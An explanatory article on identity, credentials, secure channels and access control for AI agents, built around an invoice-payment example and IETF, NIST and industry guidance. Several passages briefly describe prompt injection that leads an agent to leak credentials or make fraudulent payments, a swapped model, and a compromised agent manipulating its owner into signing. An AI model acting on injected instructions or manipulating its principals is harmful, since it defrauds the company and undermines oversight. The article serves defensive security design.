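# How identity, credentials, communication channels and access control depend on one another in AI agents

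## What do identity, credentials, channels and access control each do for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a large language model and uses tools or outside services until a task is done. Some tools only search a mailbox, but others change records or send money, and the services behind them must determine whether to carry out the agent's requests. That decision involves four security functions. Identity gives the agent a name, credentials let it prove that name, a protected channel carries its requests, and access control determines which requests a service accepts. Banks and company networks relied on all four long before AI agents existed. Each function, or layer, depends on guarantees from the others, so a fault in one can leave the rest running normally but providing very little protection.

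### One payment, step by step

Alice, who works in accounts, asks her company's invoice agent to pay invoice 4711, for 3,200 dollars. The agent can read her email, look up suppliers in a company directory and call a payments service. Alice's own limit is 5,000 dollars per payment.

What follows is a loop, which Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, break into six steps. A user or another system makes a request. The agent sends the model the available context: the request, its standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, and any earlier results. The model returns output that helps the agent choose a tool. The agent calls the tool, the tool returns a result, and the agent either goes round again or answers the user. (Their text is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, or IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards.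 A working group there has since adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft and replaced it with one of its own, so details may still change.)

The agent makes three tool calls to pay invoice 4711. The model's first output is a call to search the mailbox, and the agent runs it and finds the supplier's email with the invoice attached. The second output is a call to fetch the supplier's record, which includes a bank account number. The third is a call to pay 3,200 dollars to that account. The payments service confirms the payment, the agent adds the confirmation to the context, and the model's fourth output is a message to Alice saying that the invoice is paid. By then the context contains both Alice's request and an email written by somebody outside the company.

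The model produces text, and the ordinary program around it turns that text into network requests. The payments service therefore receives a message from running software (called a workload), not directly from the model or Alice. It must determine from that message who is asking and whether to pay.

### Four questions about a request

Identity concerns who is making a request. Security engineers use the word principal for any person, service or agent that can make a request and be held to account for it. Every principal needs an identifier, which the *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as a data object that belongs to one entity within a given context and never to another. Alice has one, and the invoice agent should have a different one. An identifier doesn't prove who sent a message, because any program can put any name in a message.

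A credential is data that a principal presents to prove that it controls an identifier or holds a permission. A staff badge, for example, shows who somebody is, while a cinema ticket shows what its holder may do and often carries no name. Authentication is the check that a request comes from the principal it names. Kasselman and colleagues say that an identifier isn't enough for an agent unless the other side can verify cryptographically that the agent it is dealing with controls that identifier.

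A secure channel can show that a request came from the agent and arrived unaltered. NIST assumes by default that a network is open to eavesdroppers and impostors at any point between the parties. The usual defence is Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind the padlock in a web browser, which hides the traffic and exposes any tampering with it. In an ordinary TLS connection, the client checks the server's identity, but the server doesn't have to check the client's. An agent can therefore confirm that it has reached the real payments service without the connection identifying the agent to that service. Mutual TLS requires both ends to prove their identity. Where a proxy or gateway ends the connection partway, the agent can sign the message instead.

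Finally, authorization is the decision about whether the agent may take a given action, and access control is the set of rules for that decision together with the mechanism that enforces them. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), an industry group's guide, bases the decision on the principal, the action, the resource, and conditions such as the time or the sensitivity of the data. The guide separates "who the agent is" from "what it can do". This lets a company lower the invoice agent's limit without renaming the agent or issuing it a new key.

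In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) name three foundational principles for agents: identification, authentication and authorization. They don't list the communication channel, though all three require information to be sent over one.

### Signatures, certificates and tokens

Much of the proof relies on public-key signatures. A principal holds two related numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a message *m*, it computes a short string, the signature *s* = Sign(private key, *m*). Verify(public key, *m*, *s*) returns true only if the matching private key signed exactly that *m*. If someone changes 3,200 to 8,200 in the message while it is in transit, the check fails.

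According to NIST, a signature provides neither secrecy nor protection against replay. A recorded copy of a signed payment order verifies just as well as the original, so a payments service that kept no record of the orders it had already carried out could pay invoice 4711 twice.

A public key on its own doesn't show whose key it is, so a certificate authority signs a document, called a certificate, stating that the key belongs to a particular identifier. If the payments service accepts the authority's public key without further proof, the authority is its trust anchor, and the service can check the certificate of any agent the authority has certified. A thief gains little by copying a certificate, because it doesn't contain the private key and a service can demand proof of possession by asking the presenter to sign a new message with that key.

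A token is a string that one server issues and another accepts. OAuth 2.0 is a widely used framework for letting a program into an account without the owner's password. Once the owner approves, an authorization server issues an access token that represents a limited permission. Many access tokens have readable fields that name the program, the user, the service that should accept the token (its audience), and what the token allows (its scope).

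*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in the same ways as any other holder, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. The standard requires TLS because an eavesdropper who reads the token can use it. Static API keys, the long password-like strings that many services give developers, also work for whoever holds them, but they typically stay valid far longer than the standard's sample token, which expires after 3,600 seconds. Kasselman and colleagues call such keys an "antipattern" for agent identity because they aren't bound to a cryptographic key, convey no identity, and are hard for operators to replace.

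### The payment with all four layers working

Suppose the company has set this up properly. Its identity system checks that the request comes from the right software, then gives the invoice agent its own identifier, a private key and a matching certificate. Alice signs in under her own name and approves the agent's access without sharing her password with it. The authorization server then issues a short-lived token that identifies both the agent and Alice and lists the payments service as its audience.

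The agent gets separate, read-only credentials for the mailbox and the supplier directory. The Coalition for Secure AI uses a similar arrangement in its worked example, with read access to invoices and purchase orders and tightly limited write access to payments. Someone who stole the mailbox token could read Alice's email but could not use the token to pay anyone.

None of these credentials goes to the model. Kasselman and colleagues forbid sharing them with it, because an attacker could plant text that the model follows as an instruction (prompt injection) and get it to disclose them. The model's third output is the payment request. It contains a tool name, an amount and an account number, and the program adds the token afterwards.

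The agent then connects to the payments service over mutual TLS. Each side presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching key, which lets the service identify the agent. TLS also detects any change to the data in transit. The service verifies the authorization server's signature on the token and checks the token's expiry time and audience. It also compares the agent named in the token with the agent on the connection. If the two differ, the caller may be using a token that isn't its own.

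The service consults its rule only after that. A sample rule from the Coalition for Secure AI would suit it. This rule allows the payment if the caller has the role of invoice agent, the person behind it is an accounts-payable analyst, the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on the approved list, and the risk score is below 70. If the supplier is approved and the score is low enough, the service pays the 3,200 dollars for invoice 4711 and logs both names. If the agent had asked for 8,200 dollars, the service would have refused the payment even though every signature was valid.

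### Alice's login, or one key for everybody

All this takes effort to set up. It is quicker for the company to give the agent Alice's username and password, or to copy one API key into every agent it runs. Invoice 4711 still gets paid, but these shortcuts change how much the payments service can determine about the request.

| What the payments service needs to know | Agent with its own identity, acting for Alice | Agent under Alice's login | One key for all agents |
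|---|---|---|---|
| Did a person or an agent send this? | An agent | Cannot tell | Cannot tell; any holder of the key could have |
| Which agent? | The invoice agent | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| Which employee asked? | Alice | Alice, if she asked at all | Cannot tell |
| Whose limit applies? | Alice's, and any separate limit for the agent | Alice's | One limit for everything that uses the key |
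| What must it block to stop this agent? | The agent's identifier | Alice's account | The key, and with it every other agent |

When the agent uses Alice's login, every part of the system works as designed. The password is correct, the connection is encrypted, and the payment of 3,200 is below her limit of 5,000. But the service treats Alice and the agent as one principal, so the company cannot set a lower limit there for the agent alone. The agent can also do everything else her account allows, whether or not paying invoices requires it. If Alice later denies having ordered a payment, the log cannot resolve the dispute, because it records her name whether she or the agent acted.

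With the shared key, the service also cannot reliably link a request to Alice, so it cannot apply her 5,000-dollar limit. The Coalition for Secure AI describes a failure scenario involving an invoice agent with broad write access to financial systems. An attacker uses prompt injection to make the agent alter supplier records and start fraudulent payments, all under a shared technical account. An investigator would then find the same account name on every line of the log, for legitimate and fraudulent payments alike.

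Many organisations let AI agents use shared accounts or human identities. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals. In it, 43 percent reported relying on shared service accounts (accounts used by software rather than a person), 31 percent reported letting agents operate under human identities, and 52 percent reported using workload identities, which are closer to the proper arrangement. These shares overlap because one organisation can do all three. Sixty-eight percent couldn't clearly distinguish human activity from agent activity. In an earlier Cloud Security Alliance survey (2026) of 285 respondents, 44 percent were using or planning to use static API keys for agents, and only 28 percent could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human or a system in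 all their environments. Aembit and Strata, which sell identity products, paid for these surveys and helped write the questions, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but these shortcuts are probably not rare.

Under Alice's login, the encryption delivers the request intact and the limit check compares the right two numbers, but the payments service has misidentified the sender. Conversely, an agent with a valid certificate could call a service that has no rules about amounts. Which of these protections is still useful when another is missing?

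## In what sense does each layer depend on the ones below it?

A protection stays useful when another is missing only if it does not depend on the missing one. Putting the layers in order makes these dependencies easier to work out, and Kasselman and colleagues propose an order in a conceptual model they call the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). Because AIMS is a conceptual model, a company could build all of it into one program or spread it over several. Its components form a stack in which "higher layers depend on guarantees provided by lower layers".

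### The AIMS stack

The agent's identifier is at the bottom of the stack. Credentials come next and bind that identifier to a cryptographic key. Provisioning is above them and covers issuing the credentials and renewing them while the agent runs. Authentication is the set of protocols the agent uses to prove its identity to a tool or a model, and authorization decides what the agent may use. Monitoring is at the top, because a company may cut an agent's access after seeing what it does. Policy and compliance run down the sides of the diagram and apply to every layer.

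The communication channel has no layer of its own. Mutual TLS appears under authentication, alongside signed messages, as one way for an agent to prove its identity. This makes it easy to overlook a fault that occurs when a proxy ends a TLS connection and opens a new one. The agent's certificate is still valid, but the tool receiving the request can no longer use the connection to link the certificate to the request.

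The stack has changed since its first version. In that version, of March 2026, attestation, meaning evidence about the code and machine behind an agent, was a separate item. Later that month Kasselman and colleagues placed it between credentials and provisioning, and compared it to the identity check a person goes through when opening an account. In version 02, of 1 June, they made attestation part of provisioning and changed the term to "posture". Version 03, of 6 July, kept this arrangement.

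According to IETF slides from the July meeting, the chairs of the Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group had not yet called for adoption of the draft. The group had adopted it by 9 September, and its version is called draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Kasselman was one of the group's two chairs in April, according to the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts*, so the adoption is weaker evidence of outside support than it may look.

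According to the IETF (2026) minutes of a meeting on 3 June, Yaron Sheffer, a reviewer who co-writes other WIMSE standards, called the project "a definite yes". His main concern was that the draft felt like a "shopping list of standards" and left unclear how the WIMSE and OAuth parts interact, especially for authorization. *Assembly Required*, written by people behind the draft and published by IDPro, a professional association for identity specialists, describes the same situation more kindly. It argues that the standards already exist and that the field has an "assembly gap". A list of standards doesn't show exactly what each layer has to guarantee to the next.

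### The payment as a proof

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) gives a precise way to state such guarantees, using a relation called "speaks for". A speaks for B, written A ⇒ B, if whenever A says something, the receiver may conclude that B says it too. A and B are principals, which include keys and connections because a person can only reach a program through something like a keyboard, a wire or a network. "Says" is also a technical term, meaning that the receiver can proceed as though B had made the statement, even if B never saw it.

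Most of the dependence between layers follows from what Lampson and colleagues call the handoff rule: if X speaks for A, and X says that B speaks for A, then B speaks for A. This rule explains why certificates work. The certificate authority already speaks for the agent's name, so it can pass that right to a particular key.

Here is the approval of invoice 4711 in this logic. A token from an authorization server replaces the delegation that Alice would sign herself in the original scheme.

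| Line | Statement | Why the payments service accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AuthorityKey ⇒ Agent | Premise: an administrator installed this key as the trust anchor |
| 2 | AuthorityKey says (AgentKey ⇒ Agent) | Premise: the certificate, whose signature verifies |
| 3 | AgentKey ⇒ Agent | From 1 and 2, by the handoff rule |
| 4 | Connection ⇒ AgentKey | Premise: in mutual TLS, the caller proved that it holds the private key |
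| 5 | Connection ⇒ Agent | From 3 and 4 |
| 6 | Connection says (Alice says "pay invoice 4711") | Premise: the request arrived on this connection |
| 7 | Agent says (Alice says "pay invoice 4711") | From 5 and 6 |
| 8 | Alice lets Agent make payments for her, and Agent accepts | Premise: the token, from a server that may speak for Alice |
| 9 | (Agent for Alice) says "pay invoice 4711" | From 7 and 8 |
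| 10 | (Agent for Alice) may pay approved suppliers up to 5,000 dollars | Premise: the access rule |
| 11 | Pay the 3,200 dollars | From 9 and 10, if the supplier is on the list |

In line 7 the agent is only quoting Alice. Lampson and colleagues point out that a principal that quotes another "could be mistaken or lying", so the quotation alone gives the agent none of her authority. The authority comes from line 8, which requires Alice to delegate and the agent to accept. Here the agent accepts by presenting the token.

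The result is a compound principal, "Agent for Alice", which lets the company write a separate, stricter rule for the agent. Alice could more simply declare Agent ⇒ Alice, but that would have the same effect as giving the agent her password. Lampson and colleagues also allow a weaker "speaks for" that covers only some statements, such as requests to read a file. A payments-only token works in much the same way.

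Each premise is valid for a limited time, and the conclusion holds only until the first one expires. If the certificate is valid for 24 hours and the token for one hour, the service has to stop approving payments after an hour unless the agent gets a new token.

The proof doesn't protect against a replayed order, because the theory doesn't represent timeliness. Lampson and colleagues handle this outside the logic, by requiring that a command channel deliver each command at most once.

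### Removing the premises

Six of the eleven lines are premises, and the other five follow from them. Without line 6, there is no request to decide on. If any other premise is removed, the service still has some information, but not enough to approve the payment.

| Missing premise | What the service still knows | What it can no longer conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Trust anchor or certificate (lines 1 and 2) | The holder of a certain key sent the order | That the key belongs to the invoice agent |
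| Key check on the connection (line 4) | A certain key belongs to the invoice agent | That the holder of that key sent this order |
| Alice's delegation (line 8) | The invoice agent sent the order and claims that Alice wants it | That the agent may act for Alice |
| Access rule (line 10) | The invoice agent, acting for Alice, wants to pay | That the company allows the payment |

The upper layers depend on the lower ones because, without the certificate, the service can't tell whether it is dealing with "Agent for Alice", the principal named in its access rule. The lower layers are still useful without the upper ones, since the service can log an accurate name even if it has no access rule.

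A missing premise is usually the safer kind of fault, because the proof can't be completed and a well-built service refuses the payment. Lampson and colleagues call such a system "fail-secure", meaning that a failed component may cause it to wrongly deny access but never to wrongly grant it.

A false premise is much worse, because the proof still reaches its conclusion. If a thief persuades the certificate authority to certify the thief's own key under the agent's name, the signature in line 2 is genuine, and lines 3, 5 and 7 follow logically. The payments service mistakes the thief for the agent, and pays if the thief also has a suitable token. The service's checks have all worked correctly, so it has no error to report.

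Some premises can't be proved inside the system. Lampson and colleagues assume that an encrypted connection speaks for a key, because this depends on the strength of the encryption and on both parties keeping their secrets. Their logic can be used to derive what follows if the private key is still secret, but not to prove that nobody else has obtained it.

### A chain or a series of barriers

In the proof above, the four security layers mostly form a chain of dependence, so the conclusion is reliable only if every premise is true. This differs from defence in depth, which security engineers often recommend and which means placing several barriers in an attacker's way so that one still holds when another fails.

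Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four layers (identity, credentials, channel and access control) is sound 99 percent of the time, and that their faults are independent. If the arrangement needs all four to be sound, the chance that it works is 0.99⁴, or about 96 percent, so it is less reliable than any single layer. If the layers are instead separate barriers, and an attacker has to get past every one, the chance that all four fail together is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million.

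The first figure depends on how finely one divides the system, since counting the six premises separately at 99 percent each gives 94 percent. It depends much less on whether faults are independent. All four layers are sound 96 percent of the time if their faults never coincide, and 99 percent of the time if they always do. Independence matters far more for the barriers. If their faults always coincide, they all fail together one time in 100, a million times as often as they would if the faults were independent. Anyone who multiplies the barriers' failure rates therefore has to show that the barriers fail independently.

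The layers are rarely independent, as the agent's private key shows. The payments service checks the key on the connection and then checks the token. But Kasselman and colleagues have the agent authenticate to the authorization server with the same credentials that it uses elsewhere. When the agent acts on its own behalf, a thief with its key can therefore request a fresh token and pass both checks. When the agent acts for Alice, the thief has a harder time, because she has to sign in and approve the access before the server issues a token. The access rule still limits each fraudulent payment to 5,000 dollars and to approved suppliers.

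Layers can also depend on a shared component. *Authentication in the Taos Operating System* (Wobber, Abadi and colleagues, 1994) describes a working system based on the "speaks for" logic, in which one operating system component manages principals, credentials and secure channels. A fault in that component could affect three of the four layers at once. Lampson and colleagues had openly accepted this kind of dependence. They encrypted traffic between machines but not between programs on the same machine, because everyone would have to rely on the operating system even with finer encryption. A company whose administrators can edit the certificate authority, the authorization server and the payment rules from one account has the same problem on a larger scale.

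A company can build real barriers, but it has to do so deliberately. In the logic, a rule can accept a request only when two named principals both make it. For example, the payments service could require an order from the invoice agent and a matching order that Alice's manager signs on her own phone. A thief would then need both keys, as long as no single administrator can replace both.

Lampson and colleagues used joint authority for logins too. A user delegated her authority jointly to her workstation's key and a temporary session key, and the workstation deleted the session key when she logged out. Somebody who broke into the workstation later could act for her only until the current delegation expired, within 30 minutes at most.

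In a June 2026 exchange on the WIMSE mailing list, Songbo Bu discussed a similar separation inside the agent, between the part that plans in natural language and the part that uses the credentials. If injected text confuses the planner, the second part still has a narrower set of rules to enforce. This separation is a barrier to the extent that the second part checks something the planner can't change.

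### Other ways to order the layers

The proof looks more like a tree with several roots than a strict stack, where each layer rests on the one directly beneath it. Lines 1 to 3 establish whose key it is, and line 4 establishes which key is on the connection. Line 5 combines these two results, which don't depend on each other. Alice's delegation comes separately, through a different server.

Lampson and colleagues kept two of these branches separate in their own system. Two machines set up an encrypted channel before either established whose channel it was. Their paper also covers channels before names, while AIMS starts with the identifier and reaches channels only at authentication. The AIMS order suits a company setting up an agent, which has to choose the agent's name before anyone can issue a certificate in that name. The paper's order suits a service receiving a request, which starts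 with a message on a connection and has to work out the name from that. Both orders put access control after authentication, which is consistent with the proof.

A separate IETF draft, which proposes a way to handle delegation across organisations, treats authorization as a set of combined questions rather than ranked layers: which workload is acting, what authority it has, who delegated that authority and through how many intermediaries, and which person is ultimately behind it. The draft also asks whether another organisation can answer all of these during the call without contacting the first one, a question AIMS has no layer for. This list may be a better guide than a stack for an agent that passes work to other agents, because the number of delegations can grow while the number of layers stays the same.

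The AIMS diagram also does not show the order in which things happen. It places provisioning above credentials, although an agent has no credential until somebody provisions one. The March diagram was odder because it placed attestation two levels above the identifier, although, according to the accompanying text, attestation is used to determine which identifier an agent gets.

### Where the loop ends

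Issuing a credential is an access decision. In version 03 of the draft, a provisioning component gathers signals about the agent and its surroundings, checks them against local policy, and issues a credential if they pass. The signals can be anything from hardware evidence to an operator's assertion, and Kasselman and colleagues don't require any particular mechanism. The payments service's access rule therefore relies on a credential that was issued under another access rule, the local policy. Anyone who can edit that policy can create a new "invoice agent", however carefully the company has written the payments service's rule.

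Credentials and channels also depend on each other. A bearer token needs TLS to protect it, and mutual TLS needs certificates, which must first reach both machines. An agent may also look up an authorization server's signing keys while it is running. If an attacker controls the connection used for that lookup, the agent may receive the attacker's keys and accept anything signed with them.

In practice, these loops don't stop the system from working, because the connection that carries today's certificate relies on a key that somebody set up earlier. Tracing the keys back eventually leads to a trust anchor. Lampson and colleagues write "It's not turtles all the way down" about the authority of the server that confirms whether certificates are still good.

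The system had several such starting points. Everyone who checked certificates had to know the certificate authority's public key beforehand. Each machine kept a private key in permanent memory, and an administrator certified the matching public key when the machine arrived. In the simplest version, the machine's start-up chip also held the digest (a short fingerprint) of one program it would run with complete trust.

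A trust anchor deserves more protection than anything else in the system, because every proof that starts from it fails if it is false. Lampson and colleagues recommended keeping the certificate authority disconnected from the network. This is possible because signed certificates can be stored in an ordinary database, where nobody can alter them without invalidating the signature. But an offline authority has to issue certificates with long lifetimes, so a stolen key could remain valid for months. They solved this with a second, online server that adds a short-lived countersignature to each certificate. An attacker who takes over only the online server can delay the cancellation of a stolen key but can't certify a new key.

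Replacing the anchor is slow because the authority has to re-sign every existing certificate with its new key and get the new public key to every client. Certificates signed with either key have to stay available until the authority finishes.

All of this assumes that someone is there at the beginning to certify a new machine. An administrator can do this by hand when the machine arrives, though even then Lampson and colleagues called a practical installation procedure "an interesting problem". Kasselman and colleagues expect provisioning to run without human help where agents start and stop constantly. A new agent there has no key to prove anything with, but the system still has to decide which name to give it.

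## How does an agent get an identity and a credential that proves it?

A company naming a new invoice agent first has to decide what the name refers to. "The invoice agent" could mean the product the company bought, the copy running in its production systems, the process working on invoice 4711, or a particular combination of code, model and configuration. An access rule can only distinguish between things that have different names or attributes, so this choice limits the rules the company can write later.

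### What the identifier names

| The identifier names | A rule the payments service could enforce | What the service could not tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| A product | Invoice agents may pay suppliers and chatbots may not | The production copy and a developer's test copy |
| A deployment | Only the production copy may pay | Ten processes in production, one of them compromised |
| A running instance | Block the seventh process and let the other nine continue | The same process before and after someone swaps its model |
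| A combination of code, model and configuration | Only the version approved in June may pay | Two processes running that version |

More specific names take more work to maintain. An instance may run for only a few minutes, so nobody can write its name into a rule beforehand. A name that includes the model version changes with every update, so somebody has to edit every rule that uses it. The sample policy in Defakto's *X.509-SVID Customization*, a manual for a commercial identity product, names the deployment instead, using the cluster of machines, the namespace (a partition of the cluster) and the service account. All copies that share these three get the same name.

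The standards leave open whether copies of an agent share one identity or each get their own. In September 2025 the IETF architecture draft for workload identity defined a workload as "a running instance of software". The March 2026 version describes it as "potentially comprising one or more running instances", so ten copies can now share a name. Kasselman and colleagues require exactly one identifier per agent, but don't settle whether ten copies are one agent or ten. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a persistent identity for the agent's lifetime in one passage and a separate identity for each running instance in another. The two recommendations are compatible if the company keeps a permanent record of the agent and derives a short-lived identity from it for each copy, which is roughly what the guide's invoice example does. Booth and colleagues also asked industry whether identities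 should be ephemeral or fixed, and whether to tie them to hardware, software or organisational boundaries, according to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

The choice matters most when someone changes the model. The Coalition for Secure AI lists as a threat an attacker replacing the approved model while the agent keeps running with the same credentials. Suppose the company tested its invoice agent with a model that ignored payment instructions in suppliers' emails, and the attacker substitutes one that follows them. The agent's name, key and certificate stay the same, so the payments service can't use them to detect the change.

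The coalition's solution is to keep the name stable and record the model separately, in a signed manifest that lists the model's identifier, version and provider. An attestation engine checks the loaded model against the manifest and adds the result to the agent's attributes, which the payments service can then require. If the proof is missing or the check fails, the system blocks the agent from high-impact actions and starts revoking its identity.

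This works best when the company runs the model itself. Kasselman and colleagues show the model as a separate party that the agent calls. If another company hosts the model, the invoice agent's machine never loads it and has nothing to compare with the manifest, so the host would have to provide the evidence.

### Registering the invoice agent

The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is a set of open standards for naming software and proving those names. Kasselman and colleagues describe its identifiers as widely deployed and mature. Each one consists of a trust domain, meaning the set of systems that accept the same trust anchor, and a path that the company chooses. The Coalition for Secure AI gives this example for an invoice agent:

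`spiffe://example.com/ns/agents/roles/invoice-agent`

SPIRE is a widely used implementation of these standards. It has a central server that signs credentials and a small program on every machine that hands them out. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* calls this program an agent, but it has nothing to do with AI, so this section calls it a helper.

An administrator first sets the local policy for the agent's credential by adding a registration entry to the server. The entry contains the identifier, the parent (usually the helper on the machine where the workload may run) and a list of selectors, which are properties a process must match in full to receive that identifier. For the invoice agent, the selectors might be the namespace "finance" and the service account "invoice-agent" in Kubernetes, a common system for running software across many machines.

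### From a new process to a certificate

On Amazon's cloud, issuance then goes like this:

1. The helper starts on a machine and obtains a document from Amazon that identifies the machine.
2. The helper sends this document to the SPIRE server over TLS. The server checks it with Amazon and issues the helper a certificate of its own.
3. The helper uses that certificate to fetch the registration entries for its machine. It requests a certificate for each workload in them, the server signs these, and the helper stores them.
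4. The invoice agent starts and asks the helper for its identity over a local socket, a connection that exists only inside the machine. It presents no password or key.
5. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, then looks up that process's properties, such as its user ID or its Kubernetes service account.
6. The helper compares these properties with the selectors. If they match, it gives the invoice agent the stored certificate.

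The server sends each helper only the entries it is authorized to have. Someone who takes over a machine in the marketing department therefore can't get the invoice agent's certificate from the helper on that machine, unless an administrator has also registered the invoice agent there.

In SPIRE, the helper generates the workload's private key. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026), a proposal by two Huawei engineers, instead has the agent generate its own key and sign the request to prove that it holds the key. A local proxy adds evidence about the agent's condition from the operating system and hardware, and the server decides whether to issue a credential. The same check applies at renewal.

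Ni and Liu also propose a credential that contains the identifiers and public keys of both the agent and its owner. The server issues it only after the owner signs the request. This gives a receiving organisation proof that somebody approved the agent, but Ni and Liu warn that a compromised agent may manipulate its owner into signing.

### The first secret

Step 4 deals with an old problem in computer security. Suppose the company protects its certificate server with a password. The invoice agent needs that password before it has any credential, so someone has to store it in the agent's files, and anyone who copies the files can request the agent's certificate. Encrypting the password doesn't help much, because the agent then needs a key to decrypt it.

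SPIRE avoids the problem by relying on systems that already have information about the invoice agent. The operating system has a record of every process it started, and the cloud platform has a record of every machine, so the agent doesn't have to supply a secret to be looked up.

The helper also needs a way to prove its own identity. Where no platform can identify the machine, an administrator can give the helper a join token, a one-time password that expires after 600 seconds by default, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*. Another option is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that holds a private key, but somebody must first put a certificate for that key on the chip. The helper must also check that the SPIRE server is genuine, using a bundle of certificates included in its configuration.

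Somebody therefore still has to set up the initial trust, but only once per machine or cloud account instead of once per agent. This saves a lot of work for a company that starts thousands of agents a day, but the company has to trust the cloud platform and everyone who can administer its cloud account. For example, the SPIRE server can use a machine's tags to decide which entries apply to it, so someone who can edit the tags may be able to move a machine into the group that runs the invoice agent.

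SPIRE identifies processes, but an AI agent isn't always a separate process. If a program runs an invoice agent and a travel agent in one process, the helper can't use that check to give them separate identities. A similar problem arises when an agent runs under Alice's user account on her laptop, because a selector for her user ID also matches her other programs.

Agents that start other agents raise the same question. At an IETF meeting in July 2026, Karthik Rampalli described sub-agents that use the credentials of the agent that started them, so every request appears to come from the first agent. Another participant asked how sub-agents could share a credential that requires proof of possession. Sub-agents in the same process can often use the same private key. The Coalition for Secure AI allows collaborating agents to share one service-account identity with a group label, although its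 adoption plan begins with eliminating shared accounts.

### What the credential contains

The certificate from step 6 follows a format that SPIFFE's *X509-SVID* defines as a restricted version of the ordinary certificates used for TLS. The main fields for the invoice agent would be:

| Field | Value | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Subject Alternative Name | The `spiffe://` identifier above | Names the agent |
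| Public key | The agent's public key | Lets a service check that the caller holds the private key |
| Basic Constraints | Not a certificate authority | Stops the agent from certifying other agents |
| Key Usage | Digital signature | Limits what the key may do |
| Extended Key Usage | Client and server authentication | Lets the agent use the certificate at either end of a TLS connection |
| Validity | One hour by default in SPIRE | Sets when the certificate expires |
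| Signature | Made with the SPIRE server's signing key | Links the certificate to the trust anchor |

A service must reject a certificate that contains more than one such identifier, because it might apply the rule for one and log the other. It must also check that the certificate belongs to an ordinary workload and not to a certificate authority. Otherwise, someone who stole an authority's certificate and key could pose as a caller.

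The certificate identifies which workload is calling, but none of these fields includes Alice's name, the 5,000-dollar limit or the model version. That information has to come from a token or from additional attributes.

SPIFFE also defines tokens. A JWT-SVID contains the identifier and is signed, but it is a bearer token, so anyone who obtains it can use it. The newer Workload Identity Token includes a public key, so a service can require the agent to prove it holds the matching private key. A company may need one of these tokens where a proxy ends the agent's TLS connection.

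### What attestation can establish

The Coalition for Secure AI defines attestation as cryptographic proof that software is what it claims to be and runs where it claims to run. SPIRE's common checks can establish less. CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* describes verification of the machine and of how the workload was set up on it. A service account only reflects how someone started a process, so if an attacker replaces the invoice agent's program file and starts it under the same service account, the replacement still matches the selectors from the example above.

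A stricter system can check the code too. Kasselman and colleagues list software integrity measurements and evidence of the software's origin as possible signals, and suggest that risky deployments may need several independent ones. The result can determine whether the agent gets a credential, which identifier it gets, what attributes the credential contains and how long it lasts.

The strongest version in the coalition's guide uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that shields running code from the rest of the machine. The agent's code runs inside it, and the environment generates a key pair there. The environment produces a signed statement, called a quote, that links the public key to measurements of the code, typically a fingerprint *h* = Hash(code) that changes if anyone alters the code. An attestation service checks the quote and issues a short-lived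 credential. The payments service can then use the credential to verify that the key's holder is running code with fingerprint *h*.

This would expose a swapped model if the measurements cover the model as well as the program around it. But the comparison only shows that the loaded files are the approved ones. An approved model that follows instructions in suppliers' emails would still pass the check.

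The measurements also don't cover what the agent reads later. If an invoice contains hidden instructions to pay a different account, the invoice agent may request that payment even though the fingerprint of its code and model hasn't changed. The coalition similarly concludes that identity alone isn't enough to decide what agents may do, because their behaviour isn't deterministic and their surroundings change.

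Attestation can also be faulty. A participant at the July IETF meeting pointed to many published vulnerabilities in this area with high severity scores. The minutes don't list them, so the remark is a reason to check a particular product but not much of a guide to how often attestation fails.

### Keeping the key in hardware

A private key in an ordinary file is easy to copy. Kasselman and colleagues recommend, but don't require, keeping keys in TPMs, secure enclaves or similar storage where available, to reduce the risk that someone extracts them. The Coalition for Secure AI reserves hardware-backed identities for high-risk, high-capability agents. It puts financial operations in that category, so the invoice agent would qualify.

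The chip prevents an attacker from copying the key, but not from using it. The invoice agent has to be able to request signatures from the chip, so an attacker who controls the agent's process usually can too. But because he can't copy the key, he can't make new signatures once the company shuts him out of the machine.

It also matters whose key is in the hardware. SPIRE can use a TPM to identify a machine while the invoice agent's key is stored in ordinary memory. SPIRE can store the server's signing key on disk, in memory, or in an outside service such as Amazon's key management system. That key is normally the trust anchor, so it should get the better protection first.

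### Static API keys

An API key needs none of this setup. The payments service generates a long random string, records which account it belongs to, and accepts any request that includes it. A developer pastes the string into the agent's configuration, and the agent works within minutes. *Back to the Future*, a post by two NIST staff members, acknowledges that this is often the fastest way to get a trial running.

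The same simplicity led Kasselman and colleagues to call static keys an antipattern. The service only compares strings, so it can't distinguish a stolen copy from the original. NIST adds that API keys give broad access to a service and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files, markdown files and logs. To replace a key, the company has to find and change every copy without interrupting the programs that use it.

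The Coalition for Secure AI is less strict. It accepts narrowly limited API keys for legacy systems or for agents with low capability and low risk, if the company replaces the keys often, monitors their use and moves towards short-lived identities over time. It also allows API keys for simple, predictable calls with minimal permissions. An agent that looks up answers to common questions would qualify, and someone who stole its key could do little with it.

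The two positions differ less than the word "antipattern" suggests. Neither would allow the invoice agent a static key for payments. Kasselman and colleagues also accept that some older systems can't read modern credentials, in which case the agent can exchange its main credential for a secondary one that the older system can read. If a supplier's system accepts only an API key, the company could keep that key in a gateway and have the invoice agent authenticate to the gateway with its certificate. The key would still have all its weaknesses, but the company would have only one copy to protect and replace.

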